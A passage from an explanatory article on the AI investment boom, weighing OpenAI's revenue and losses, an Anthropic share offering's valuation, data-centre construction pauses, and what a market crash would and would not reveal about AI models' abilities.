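Optimists can point to real sales. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier, and Vamvakidis and Wu describe "exceptional earnings growth" at the companies driving the boom. Unlike many dot-com companies, the largest spenders also have profitable businesses in advertising, software or shopping. Binky Chadha of Deutsche Bank said during the November sell-off that growth and earnings remained strong. Investors still wanted AI shares that month, when Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

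That offering valued Anthropic at $1.414 trillion. With a required return of 8 per cent and growth of 5 per cent, the formula would justify this price only if Anthropic made a profit of about $42 billion next year. A much smaller profit could justify it if profits then grew very fast for some years, but the price would depend even more on the distant future.

OpenAI's revenue stopped growing for two months after a muted response to its latest model. This is the pessimists' best evidence, but two months is a short time, and some customers may have moved to competitors. OpenAI's losses are harder to dismiss, because many people will use a service that costs more to provide than they pay. To break even in the third quarter with the same costs, OpenAI would have had to more than double its prices without losing any customers.

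Part of the recent fall had little to do with demand. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity due to be added in the United States in 2028. Pauses would hurt companies that build data centres or supply them with chips, but could make existing data centres more valuable if demand kept growing.

The demand is real, but it doesn't yet justify the spending. To justify it, revenue has to grow several times over before the current chips are out of date. Revenue has grown that fast before, so this could happen, but lenders who are counting on it have little room for delay.

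### What a crash would show about AI

A crash wouldn't show that AI is merely statistics. When Nvidia's shares fell 9 per cent on 5 November, the abilities of AI models didn't change. Prices can fall because interest rates rise, voters oppose data centres or a competitor offers the same service for less. A crash caused by AI replacing profitable firms would even be evidence against the sceptics' forecast. High share prices during the boom weren't proof that models could reason, either.

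The reasons customers gave for spending less would be more informative. If they cancelled because agents kept making errors in unfamiliar cases, that would support the view that models depend too heavily on familiar patterns. If they switched to a cheaper model that did the same work, that would suggest AI was useful but hard to make money from. Either way, the company they left would lose revenue, and its share price might fall equally far.

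A crash could also slow AI progress by cutting off the money for larger models. Sceptics might then take the slowdown as proof that learning from data had reached its limit, even though developers had only run out of money to test whether it had.
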